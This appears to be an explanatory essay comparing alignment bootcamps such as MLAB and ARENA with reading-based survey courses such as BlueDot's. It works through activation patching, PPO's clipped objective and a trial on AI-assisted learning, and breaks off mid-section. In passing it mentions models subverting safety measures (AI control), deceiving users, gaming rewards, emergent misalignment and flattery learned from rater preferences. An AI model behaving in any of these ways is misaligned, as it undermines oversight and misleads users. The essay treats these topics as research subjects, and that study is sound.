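# Hands-on Bootcamps and Reading-Based Survey Courses as Training for Judging Alignment Research

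## The two kinds of course and the judgment they are meant to train

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research is the study of how to build and use AI systems that do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, adds that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. Newcomers usually enter the field through one of two kinds of short course. A bootcamp runs full-time for several weeks, and participants learn mainly by writing code. Much of this work is reimplementation, which means writing one's own working version of a known model, algorithm or experiment. A survey course is shorter or part-time, and participants read about many lines of research and discuss them in small groups.

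People who finish either kind of course soon have to decide what to work on. Deciding well takes research judgment, the ability to tell which questions, methods and experiments are worth pursuing. Researchers often call it "research taste". Bootcamp designers and survey course designers have different ideas about how beginners develop it.

### Some machine-learning terms

Most alignment research today deals with neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on, usually after a small extra step without which all the layers together would be equivalent to a single multiplication. The weights are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from random weights, measures how far the network's output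 is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After enough repetitions, the network can do its task, but its developers still have no readable description of how it does so, because the method is spread across millions or billions of weights.

The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It cuts text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from one position in the text to another, so that the numbers for a pronoun late in a sentence can include information about the name it refers to. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token.

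Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. In a well-known example, GPT-2, an early language model, is given the words "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to" and predicts "Anna". Researchers traced which parts of the network detect the repeated name and which parts copy the other name, then altered those parts to see whether the prediction changed as their explanation implied.

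Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, without showing it the correct action at each step. Developers use it to turn a raw language model into an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. It matters for alignment because a model can earn the reward in ways its developers never wanted. An evaluation tests whether a model has a certain capability or tendency, such as the ability to break into a computer system or a readiness to deceive its user. A good result on an evaluation applies only to the situations it tested.

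### Why a newcomer has to choose

A research agenda is a set of connected research questions with a shared theory of change, which is an account of the steps by which answering them would make AI safer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in an annual series, sorts about 800 links under more than seventy headings. One heading is AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its developers' safety measures. Another is a mathematical theory of what it would mean for two intelligent agents to be aligned with each other. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of them. A commenter from one of the listed groups complained that the titles given for its work appeared to have been made up by a machine. The review works well as a directory, but two hours per entry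 is too little to establish which agendas deserve years of someone's work.

Researchers also disagree about what is on the list. Some interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer networks completely, while others prefer lighter tools aimed at concrete safety problems. One small theoretical agenda in the *Shallow review* starts from the worry that later AI systems may run on quite different computational foundations, so present tools for reading and steering networks would not work on them. In a one-line comment on the review, a reader claimed without further argument that control research mostly makes catastrophe more likely because it reduces the chance of an early warning. A beginner runs into this sort of disagreement within a week, and no textbook settles it.

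Richard Ngo, who compiled the best-known survey curriculum, explains in a follow-up that agreement is scarce because alignment researchers aim to shape the goals of systems that do not yet exist, which makes their work more speculative than research in most fields. He tells readers not to assume a consensus on the usefulness of any direction, and to judge for themselves whether a technique might still work on far more capable systems. UK AISI likewise warns that methods suited to today's models may not work on future ones. A method can therefore succeed on current models within months and turn out years later to be a dead end. In the meantime, someone who chose that agenda would have published and received praise, with little sign that anything was wrong.

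### Two definitions of research judgment

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, defines research taste narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Olah thinks taste is hard to develop because properly testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback only a few times a year. Olah also describes the trap of trying to pick the perfect problem, or waiting for a brilliant insight, before doing any research in the area, which some people fall into. Olah thinks taste requires both theoretical knowledge and direct acquaintance with the work, and that helping on someone else's project is a good way to gain that acquaintance.

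Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, uses the term much more broadly, to cover every open-ended decision in a project where no obvious procedure gives the answer. These decisions include which problem to choose, whether an odd result is a discovery or an artefact, whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations, when to drop a line of inquiry, and which finding to put at the centre of the paper. Nanda groups them together because they draw on the same knowledge and concepts, so getting better at one tends to help with the rest.

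Nanda's list contains Olah's as one item, the choice of problem. The other items are decisions inside a project that somebody has already chosen. Tactical judgment is about the next step inside a project, such as which experiment to run or whether a result is an artefact. Strategic judgment is about which problem or research agenda to work on.

Suppose a researcher trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal numbers to detect when the model is processing a false statement, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time. Most of the false statements in the data contain the word "not". A researcher with good tactical judgment would suspect that the classifier has only learned to detect that word, and would spend an afternoon testing it on false statements without it. The strategic question is whether to spend the next two years on lie detection or on control. An afternoon's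 experiment can't settle that, because the answer depends on how future models will represent what they know and on whether a developer would act on a detector's alarm.

Some decisions require both kinds of judgment. After two months of null results, a researcher has to ask whether the experiments were poor and whether the problem was a poor choice. The distinction is still useful because a person can be good at one kind of judgment and bad at the other. For example, a careful experimenter may spend years on a question whose answer would change nothing.

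Nanda also breaks judgment into parts. One is intuition, which grows slowly as a researcher makes decisions and sees how they turn out. Others are explicit knowledge of the field and an understanding of which problems matter, which Nanda considers easier to pick up from papers and conversations with experts. If that is right, neither writing code nor reading is enough on its own to train judgment.

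### Where the courses came from

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, held the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January 2022. They announced three weeks of teaching for about twenty people in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, and 28 took part, according to Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, who co-founded App Academy, a commercial school with full-time programming courses where Shlegeris had been a student. MLAB used the same format to teach machine learning to people who could already program well and had about a year of university mathematics.

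The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a later bootcamp in London, described its second round, in 2023, as comparable to MLAB but longer, with more room for supervised projects. O'Rourke and McDougall report in *ARENA 2.0* that the curriculum combined MLAB's material with a deep-learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton and lessons from ARENA's first round. ARENA has since shortened the programme. It scheduled its ninth round for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with an optional week on the basics of neural networks, one week on transformers and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, one on evaluations, and a final week for a capstone, a short independent project.

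ARENA's stated goals have also changed. In 2023, according to O'Rourke and McDougall, one of its three goals was to help participants inform their own views of different alignment agendas. ARENA's report on its eighth round, held in May and June 2026, lists four success criteria: finding strong participants, teaching them machine-learning skills, connecting them with the field and speeding up their careers. The criteria no longer include helping participants form views about agendas, though participants may well still do so through guest talks and lunches with researchers in the same building.

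The main survey course began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. Ngo compiled the curriculum, which was called AGI Safety Fundamentals and later AI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.) An early outline, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, set eight weeks of reading and a final project. Groups of four to six people met weekly with a facilitator and spent the first half of the course on arguments for worrying about advanced AI before turning to technical proposals. Ngo aimed to give people from a wide range of backgrounds a high-level understanding of the alignment problem and some key research directions. The team that ran the early rounds founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to focus on such courses, and more than 10,000 people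 have since taken one, including those on governance and biosecurity. The current successor to Ngo's course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours over either six days or six weeks.

### The rival claims

Many bootcamp designers believe that people judge research well only after doing some. Shlegeris built MLAB around implementing small things rather than reading papers or replicating whole ones, because he thought quick feedback makes people learn faster. Participants were surprised to find so little about alignment in the main curriculum. Shlegeris replied, in Redwood Research's announcement of the second round, that alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so a beginner might as well study the systems directly and apply the knowledge to alignment later. O'Rourke and McDougall come closer to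 a claim about judgment. They consider it crucial that participants engage with agendas hands-on and find out whether ideas they have read about work in practice. Ngo, who designs reading courses, still advises most early-career alignment researchers to prioritize their own engineering or research projects over reading the whole follow-up curriculum.

The opposing claim is that people cannot choose well among agendas they have never compared. BlueDot Impact's course is aimed partly at researchers who already understand how models work but do not know the field well enough to see where their skills would matter most. It promises them an overview of the field and "strategic clarity about which safety problems matter most". Learning to rebuild GPT-2 from memory does not teach a person whether control is a better use of the next two years than interpretability. The weakness of the claim is that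 comparing agendas requires some way of telling a sound one from a well-written one, and a beginner with no experience of experiments may judge them by the quality of the writing.

The two claims are largely compatible. Practice clearly trains tactical judgment, and few defenders of survey courses would deny it. The dispute is over whether tactical experience also improves strategic choices. If it does, bootcamp graduates should be better than survey graduates at identifying where an unfamiliar research agenda is likely to fail. Otherwise, they should be no better at this than other capable programmers, and may keep working on whatever they practised.

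Both kinds of course may also be too short to train strategic judgment. Olah estimates that testing one research idea often takes months. An ARENA capstone project takes a week, and BlueDot's whole course takes less time than an ordinary working week. On this view, a course can provide ingredients such as coding skill, knowledge of the agendas and contacts in the field, while strategic judgment forms later, over years of research. It would then make more sense to ask which course better prepares people to learn that judgment afterwards than which course produces it. Any comparison also has to account for the difference in hours. O'Rourke and McDougall planned for at least 240 hours per participant in 2023, eight times the length of BlueDot's present course, so a bootcamp could show better results simply because its participants spent longer at it.

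## What participants learn by rebuilding known results

Bootcamp participants spend most of the day writing short programs whose correct output is already known. Lectures prepare them for these exercises, and teaching assistants help them when they get stuck. They work on questions without a known answer only in the last few days.

### From lecture to capstone

MLAB, first held in January 2022, set the pattern for later bootcamps. According to Redwood Research's outline of that round, participants began with PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. In week one they wrote a program that renders images, rebuilt the image-recognition network ResNet, and made a small version of part of PyTorch, including the code that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. In week two they rebuilt two language models, BERT and GPT-2. Week three covered reinforcement learning,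 more interpretability, and ways of splitting a large model across many processors. The optional fourth week was for projects and question sessions with alignment researchers. Only one day, also optional, covered a specific open problem in alignment, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, on top of daily lectures and readings. In pair programming, two people work on the same code, usually with one typing while the other checks and makes suggestions. Redwood warned applicants that not everyone would finish each day's material, and preferred that participants understand it deeply rather than finish it all.

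ARENA's eighth round kept this form. It ran in May and June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office where many safety researchers work. Each day starts with a lecture, and then participants work through exercises in pairs. In a typical exercise, they read an explanation of one idea and write a short function, with hints, a test and a model solution provided. Each evening they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to match people who work well together. A pair that gets stuck can call a teaching assistant through a "summon TA" function in Slack. In ARENA's feedback, many participants said the assistants were one of the best things about the course. About ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, mostly for being too fast, and some suggested reading the material first and meeting for questions afterwards. Opinions differed most about pair programming.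 In the interpretability week, some participants got through only about half of the exercises.

The exercises have moved closer to alignment since MLAB, whose participants had wondered where the alignment content was. Participants still build GPT-2 from scratch, but they also repeat published interpretability experiments, train language models on human preferences, write evaluations and try out methods of AI control. Before the eighth round, ARENA added a chapter on "alignment science" with five sets of exercises, each meant to take a day or two. One deals with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. ARENA's participants can now spend whole days on alignment experiments, though they are still repeating ones that others have already done.

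Guest speakers come at least twice a week. In 2026 they included researchers from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Several participants said the evening talks were among the most useful parts of the programme for understanding how different organisations do safety work and whom they hire. The final week is mainly for capstone projects, but also includes careers talks and one-to-one conversations with former participants. The eighth round also had a hackathon, which gave people a second chance to run their own small project.

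Participants repeatedly told ARENA that they learnt most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. One said the most valuable things they gained were ideas from conversation and a sense of what people in the field consider important. A participant in the previous round had not expected to learn so much from talking to others at meals and while programming. This matters for a comparison with survey courses, because participants learn about research agendas from these conversations, which come more from sharing a workplace with others than from the exercises. Someone who joined the meals but wrote no code could have had the same conversations. They also have an obvious bias, since a newcomer hears which problems the people in that office think important and has little means of checking whether they are right.

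### Why Shlegeris chose small exercises

Shlegeris explained MLAB's design in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Taking pleasure in being wrong* (2022). He argued that people learn quick tasks much better than slow ones, mainly because they get more repetitions, and that programmers should practise anything that takes less than a minute until they are fast at it. He thought many software engineers were slow at writing the five lines of code that reorder or filter a list. In his view, this wastes time and makes them lose track of the larger problem, since it is easier to keep something in mind for one minute than for two.

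Shlegeris thought that replicating a whole machine-learning paper was a poor way to start, though newcomers were often advised to do it. A replication may take a week, each experiment may run for hours, and when the result doesn't match, the beginner has little idea why. The cause could be a typing error, a detail missing from the paper or bad luck in the random starting weights. Small exercises avoid most of these problems and give answers more often. An eight-hour day has room for 24 twenty-minute exercises, while a week-long replication gives one answer that is often unclear.

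In the GPT-2 exercise, participants rebuild a model that is hard and expensive to train, but whose code Shlegeris estimated at about 150 lines. OpenAI published both the code and the trained weights, so participants can write each part themselves, load the weights and feed the same sentence to both versions. A correct copy produces the same numbers as the original at every layer. If the numbers match through the second layer and differ from the third onward, participants know to look for a mistake in the third. They get a definite answer within seconds, without training a model.

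Shlegeris's other reason to care about basics concerns judgment more than speed. He compared understanding a subject to peripheral vision. People feel that they see a whole room in detail, although they see only the centre of their view clearly, and they can feel the same way about a subject they half know. He recommended that people look for the simplest question in a field that they can't answer. People who rebuild a model have to face such questions. A reader can accept that attention carries information between positions in a text without working out the details, but a programmer has to decide which positions can receive information from which others. If the model has access to the word it should predict, it will score suspiciously well. Someone who has made that mistake is more likely to recognise it in another person's results.

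Shlegeris emphasised interpretability throughout MLAB because he thought it was a good way to learn how the systems work. Otherwise he taught general machine learning, because he thought alignment research takes the same skills. That argument is convincing as far as technique goes. But if it is right, an engineer with no interest in safety could take the course and learn nearly the same things. Anything MLAB taught about judging the quality of research would then apply to machine learning in general, and would not particularly help participants choose between, say, interpretability and control.

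Shlegeris didn't think drill works for everything. In the same interview, he said that most of what he knew about managing people could be taught through many short case studies, as long as each one gives the outcome. Spencer Greenberg, the host, objected that people disagree about what the manager in a case should have done, and that nobody knows what would have happened if the manager had decided differently. Choosing a research agenda resembles management in this respect, since there is no published code to check the choice against.

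### Exercise one: activation patching

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a network matter for a particular answer. ARENA teaches it on GPT-2 small, using many sentences of the same form as the one about Anna, Tom and the bag. The model has 144 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention mechanism. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the model.

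The first run uses the clean prompt, "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", and the right answer is "Anna". The program stores every head's output. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, in which "Anna" replaces the second "Tom", so the right answer becomes "Tom". The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the program overwrites one head's output with the value stored in the first run. If the answer moves back towards "Anna", that head carries information the model uses to pick the name.

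To measure the movement, participants use logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference is the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Tom". Suppose it is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The recovery score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75.

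A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. "Anna" is about twenty times as likely as "Tom" in the clean run and about four and a half times as likely in the patched run. Participants repeat the third run for every head and plot the scores, and a few heads stand out.

Calculating the score takes one line of code. Participants need tactical judgment to interpret a score of 0.75 and recognize how it could mislead. Heads depend on one another, so several heads in a chain can each score highly, and their scores need not add up to 1. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the head is responsible for three quarters of the effect.

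The choice of measure also affects which heads stand out. Suppose another head works against the right answer, and restoring it moves the logit difference from −3.0 to −4.0. Its recovery score is −1.0 / 6.0, or about −0.17, which is visible on a plot. If the two names shared all the probability, the probability of "Anna" would fall from roughly 5 per cent to 2 per cent. The score on that measure would be only about −0.03, because the probability was already so low that it had little room to fall. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in real data. With swapped names as the corruption, the probability measure detected only one of the two heads in this network that are known to suppress the right name, while logit difference detected both.

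They also compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. One replaces a name with another name, as above, and the other adds random noise to the numbers that represent the name. The two methods picked out different sets of heads. In a separate test of where a larger version of GPT-2 looks up facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping words did. Noise also made one early head appear to harm performance on the names task, although previous work had shown that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism under study by giving the network inputs unlike any in its training. They recommend swapping words and measuring logit difference.

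The direction of patching also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide for practitioners, explains that copying a clean value into a corrupted run shows whether the part was sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted value into a clean run shows whether the part was necessary to maintain it. Beginners easily confuse these two experiments. If two heads both detect that a name occurs twice, breaking one of them may change nothing, because the other still detects the repetition. A participant who tried only the second experiment might conclude that neither head matters.

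The exercise teaches people who judge interpretability papers to ask how the researchers corrupted their prompts and whether another measure would have given the same picture. It doesn't teach them whether the circuit, the group of model parts that together perform a task, is worth studying. The original researchers found 26 heads in this one. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually find circuits with one narrow form of prompt, and that it was unclear whether the same parts perform the task when the wording changes. Even a circuit that stayed the same across all wordings would explain only how an old, small model completes one type of sentence. Whether such explanations could ever add up to a safety check on a much larger model is a question about the whole agenda, and the exercise's recovery score of 0.75 is correct whatever the answer. Nanda, whose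 demonstration notebook was the starting point for ARENA's version of the exercise, was once very hopeful about reverse-engineering networks completely and now thinks the project is basically doomed.

### Exercise two: the clipped objective in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers have used to train language models on human preferences. The model produces a batch of actions, which for a language model are tokens, and receives rewards. The algorithm then adjusts the model several times using the same batch, each time making well-rewarded actions more likely. PPO limits how much the model changes on each batch, because too large a change can make its behaviour collapse.

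It uses two numbers for each action. The ratio r is the probability the updated model gives the action divided by the probability it had when the model collected the batch, so r = 1.5 means that the action has become 50 per cent more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and it is negative for an action that turned out worse. The algorithm tries to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over the batch:

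min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A).

The clip function leaves r unchanged if it lies between 1−ε and 1+ε and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an action has r = 1.5 and A = 2. The unclipped product is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0, and the clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective takes the smaller value, 2.4. Making the action more likely wouldn't raise the objective any further, so the action contributes nothing to the update of the model's weights.

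Beginners often wonder why the PPO formula takes a minimum when it already clips the ratio. Oakland University's *PPO Clipped Surrogate Objective*, an interactive teaching page, sorts ratios outside the clipping limits into four cases. Changing the signs and ratios in the same numerical example shows how the cases differ.

| r | A | rA | Clipped r × A | Objective | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
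| 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No further push |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Makes a good action more likely again |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No further push |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Makes a bad action less likely again |

In the last row, a bad action has become more likely, and the algorithm should correct this. Clipping alone would hold the objective at −2.4 however large r became, so training would never correct it. Taking the minimum gives −3.0, which still changes with r, so training can make the action less likely again.

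A participant who leaves out the minimum gets no error message. The model may even improve for a while, and the only symptom is slow or unstable learning. Finding such faults takes tactical judgment that matters in all reinforcement-learning research. The definition of r provides one useful check. Before the first adjustment on a new batch, the updated model and the old one are identical, so r should be exactly 1 for every action. If r is still exactly 1 after several adjustments, the program is probably recalculating the old probabilities with the new model, and the clipping does nothing. Someone who has spent an afternoon finding this bug will check r before believing a claim that a new training method beats PPO, because the comparison may have used a faulty version of PPO that is easy to beat.

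However, the formula takes the advantage as an input, and the hard questions for alignment are about where the advantage comes from. If raters prefer flattering answers, those answers get a positive advantage, and even a correct implementation of PPO will train the model to flatter. Participants can get every number in the table right without asking whether human ratings are a sound basis for training models that know more than the raters, or whether improving PPO makes anyone safer.

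### What the exercise writer has already decided

Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, builds a set of exercises in two passes. In the first pass, he replicates the published result, starting from working code where he can find it and writing explanations of anything he doesn't understand. He did this for three of ARENA's exercise sets, mostly over a single intense weekend each. In the second pass, he divides the work into functions that each test one idea and turns the places where he got stuck into hints. He likes every section to end with a satisfying plot or piece of model output. He decided against exercises on one influential technique partly because it was no longer an active area of research, and partly because it requires carefully following a fixed procedure and wouldn't be much fun for students.

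These are sensible teaching decisions, but they remove most of what a researcher has to judge. McDougall chose the problem and knew the method worked. He ran into the dead ends during his own replication, and participants see them only as hints. He probably got more practice in research judgment from writing the exercises than participants get from solving them, though even he was following someone else's paper.

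Because the exercises have no dead ends, they may also teach participants to assume that every unexpected result is a bug. When a participant's plot differs from the model solution, the participant's code is wrong. In research the code is usually wrong too, so suspicion is a good reflex, but sometimes an odd result is real and there is no correct plot to compare it with. Someone trained only on exercises has never had to decide when to stop looking for a bug and believe the data, or had to abandon a project because the idea was bad.

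ARENA's week on evaluations comes closest to open-ended research. Participants found its exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks and got less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some asked for clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. Several who criticised the week still said ARENA should keep it.

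Better teaching can fix part of this problem. Suppose an evaluation has 50 questions, and one model gives deceptive answers to 30 of them and another to 25. The gap is ten percentage points, but with so few questions the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce) is also about ten points. An instructor can explain that in fifteen minutes, and can also explain why a baseline matters. If the first model gives false answers to 28 of the same questions when it has no reason to deceive anyone, the evaluation has mostly measured gaps in the model's knowledge.

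Other parts of the request are harder to meet. Two people can write quite different evaluations of deception that both run without errors, and no reference implementation exists to show which one better predicts how a model behaves when real money or power is at stake. So the method that works so well for GPT-2, writing a piece and checking it against the original, can't answer the participants' question. They asked it in the one week when they had to design something instead of rebuilding existing work.

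Capstone projects do let participants choose a question. They have to find something small enough, decide what would count as an answer and cut their plans when an experiment fails partway through the week. This is good practice in tactical judgment, and it may teach them a little about choosing problems, because they find out how much smaller a feasible question is than the one they started with. But they have to produce something within a week that also includes careers talks, which encourages them to pick questions that are quick to answer. Several participants in the eighth round wanted more time for projects.

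### When an AI assistant writes the code

Participants in 2022 had to write their own 150 lines of GPT-2. An AI assistant can now produce those lines, the patching code and the PPO objective from a one-sentence request. Participants in ARENA's eighth round listed working with coding agents, which write, run and correct programs on their own, among the topics they most wanted added. If reimplementation teaches anything useful, participants now benefit only if they choose to write some of the code that an assistant could write for them.

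The most direct evidence on what participants lose by delegating to AI comes from a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly and had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. All of the programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programs with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

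The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, an effect of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Anthropic gives the averages as 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without. (That 17-point gap is slightly larger than the 4.15-point difference, which is about 15 per cent of 27.) The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance, but everyone who had it finished both programs, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

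The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the greater number of errors people encountered without the assistant. The median participant in that group encountered three, compared with one in the AI group, and more of its errors came from misunderstanding Trio. These participants had to work out what they had misunderstood, and the quiz then tested them on it. The comparison by question type was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but it fits the PPO exercise, in which people learn most from the missing minimum when they have to find it themselves.

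Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
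| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more skilled. Still, the range of scores is large, and most of the people in the better half of the table did about as well as those who had no assistant. Participants who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so copying a transformer line by line from a model solution is unlikely to teach much, with or without AI.

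The trial has limits as a guide to bootcamps. It lasted about an hour, and the quiz came immediately afterward and tested knowledge of a programming library rather than research judgment. The trial also didn't compare AI help with human help. Bootcamp participants can call a teaching assistant whenever they get stuck, and a teaching assistant who simply fixes the bug may harm their learning in the same way. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave even less for the person to do, but they didn't test an agent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar, repeated finding in controlled experiments that AI help can improve people's immediate work while their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, with much depending on how the help is designed.

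Course organisers could ban AI assistants during exercises, but the trial's pilot studies suggest this is hard to enforce. On the first recruitment platform, about a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Bootcamp participants have better reasons to comply, since they came to learn. They also have a partner beside them and a day's material to get through, which could make them more or less likely to comply.

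BlueDot Impact takes nearly the opposite position on projects. Its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* (2026) advises people on its 30-hour project course to let AI write all of their code. ("Vibe-coding" means describing a program to an AI model and accepting what it writes without working through every line.) According to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project*, the course follows the survey course, so most participants come to it from reading. BlueDot argues that nobody can learn both engineering and research in 30 hours, and that participants should practise research taste, meaning which experiments to run and how to change their minds when results are surprising. It says this taste develops only over many rounds of experiments, and participants who spend hours on code that an assistant could write in minutes have time for fewer of them.

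In 2022 Shlegeris wanted fast feedback through many repetitions of writing code. BlueDot applies the same argument to research decisions, and wants many repetitions of choosing an experiment and seeing the result. Shlegeris had been trying out the view, in deliberately exaggerated form, that the hard part of machine learning is the engineering and that intuition matters less than he once thought. To the extent that assistants now do the engineering, more of the remaining difficulty is in deciding what to build. Shen and Tamkin's result doesn't refute BlueDot's argument, because someone who wants to learn about deception in language models doesn't need to remember how Trio works.

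The two positions do conflict over whether people can judge an experiment when they don't understand its code. BlueDot accepts that researchers must be sure the code runs the experiment they intended. It advises them to ask the same model for a summary and keep questioning it until they are confident. In the trial, people who questioned the assistant to understand its code scored highest, and people who kept asking it to check and fix things scored lowest. BlueDot's advice could lead to either kind of questioning. Feeling confident is also a poor reason for a beginner to stop asking questions. An assistant asked to run activation patching may add noise to the prompt and measure probability. The code is then correct and the plot looks clean, but the experiment is open to Zhang and Nanda's objections. A user who has never had to choose a measure is unlikely to ask which one the assistant chose.

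Nanda advises people entering interpretability to combine unaided coding with heavy use of AI. He tells them to spend at most a month writing a simple transformer from scratch and learning a few core techniques, such as activation patching, well enough to code them on a small model without help. During that month they should constantly use language models as tutors, for instance by explaining a technique in their own words and asking for criticism. Since models tend to flatter, he suggests presenting the explanation as someone else's. Once people start research, he thinks it is a mistake not to make AI a core part of how they write code. He found one group of researchers he mentored strikingly better than those he had mentored six months earlier, and he attributed much of the improvement to better models. This is one supervisor's impression of work produced with AI, which can improve even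 if people's unaided skill does not.

His order makes sense for these exercises. The patching code is short, and a participant can write it once by hand, with both measures and both kinds of corruption, in an afternoon. After that, the participant loses little by letting an assistant run the same analysis on twenty models, and can spend the week choosing which comparisons to make and reading the plots with some idea of how they could be wrong.

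## What participants learn by reading and discussing research agendas

Participants in a survey course finish with opinions rather than working code, so it matters how they form those opinions and whether anything tests them.

### The parts of a survey course

As of late 2026, BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety course has six units of about five hours each. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing on their own, then meet about eight peers and a facilitator on Zoom for two hours. BlueDot says that an AI safety expert leads every discussion and challenges participants' assumptions. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* lists the topics of the middle units as training safer models, detecting danger, understanding how models work and limiting harm. In the last unit, participants spend nearly two hours choosing a focus and another hour writing a one-page plan.

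Reading about several agendas gives participants alternatives to compare. Someone who knows only interpretability can ask whether it seems useful, but after reading about control they can also ask which of the two would help more if a model were hiding its intentions. BlueDot Impact (2025) offers a common frame for such comparisons, "defence-in-depth", which has five layers: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining what models do, helping society withstand attacks, and adapting to advanced AI. Interpretability belongs to the detection layer and control belongs to the constraint layer. Participants can use the frame to see which agendas serve similar purposes, but not to rank them, since BlueDot's reason for wanting many layers is that nobody knows which ones will work.

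Writing makes participants take a position. They can read an article on five techniques without preferring any of them, but they have to choose one to write a one-page plan. In a sister course, BlueDot Impact asks participants to write down their overall view and the two or three uncertainties that, if resolved, would significantly change it. They have then said in advance what evidence would change their minds, which makes it harder to explain that evidence away later.

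Discussion brings out objections that a person reading alone might miss. In one of BlueDot's 2024 sessions, participants voted by gut feeling on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". Pairs then compared their votes and looked for the belief that had led them to disagree.

MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes a reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that has eight weekly meetings in small sections led by teaching assistants, with no homework. This suits busy students but leaves little time for any one text. MAIA's *Week 5* covers both scalable oversight and control, and lists four core readings, including the original research paper on control. Participants should learn to compare several approaches and describe their limitations, but none of the learning objectives requires them to say which approach they would work on.

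### Teach and swap

BlueDot's facilitators often have participants teach one another. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) gives full instructions, for example in its session on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly.

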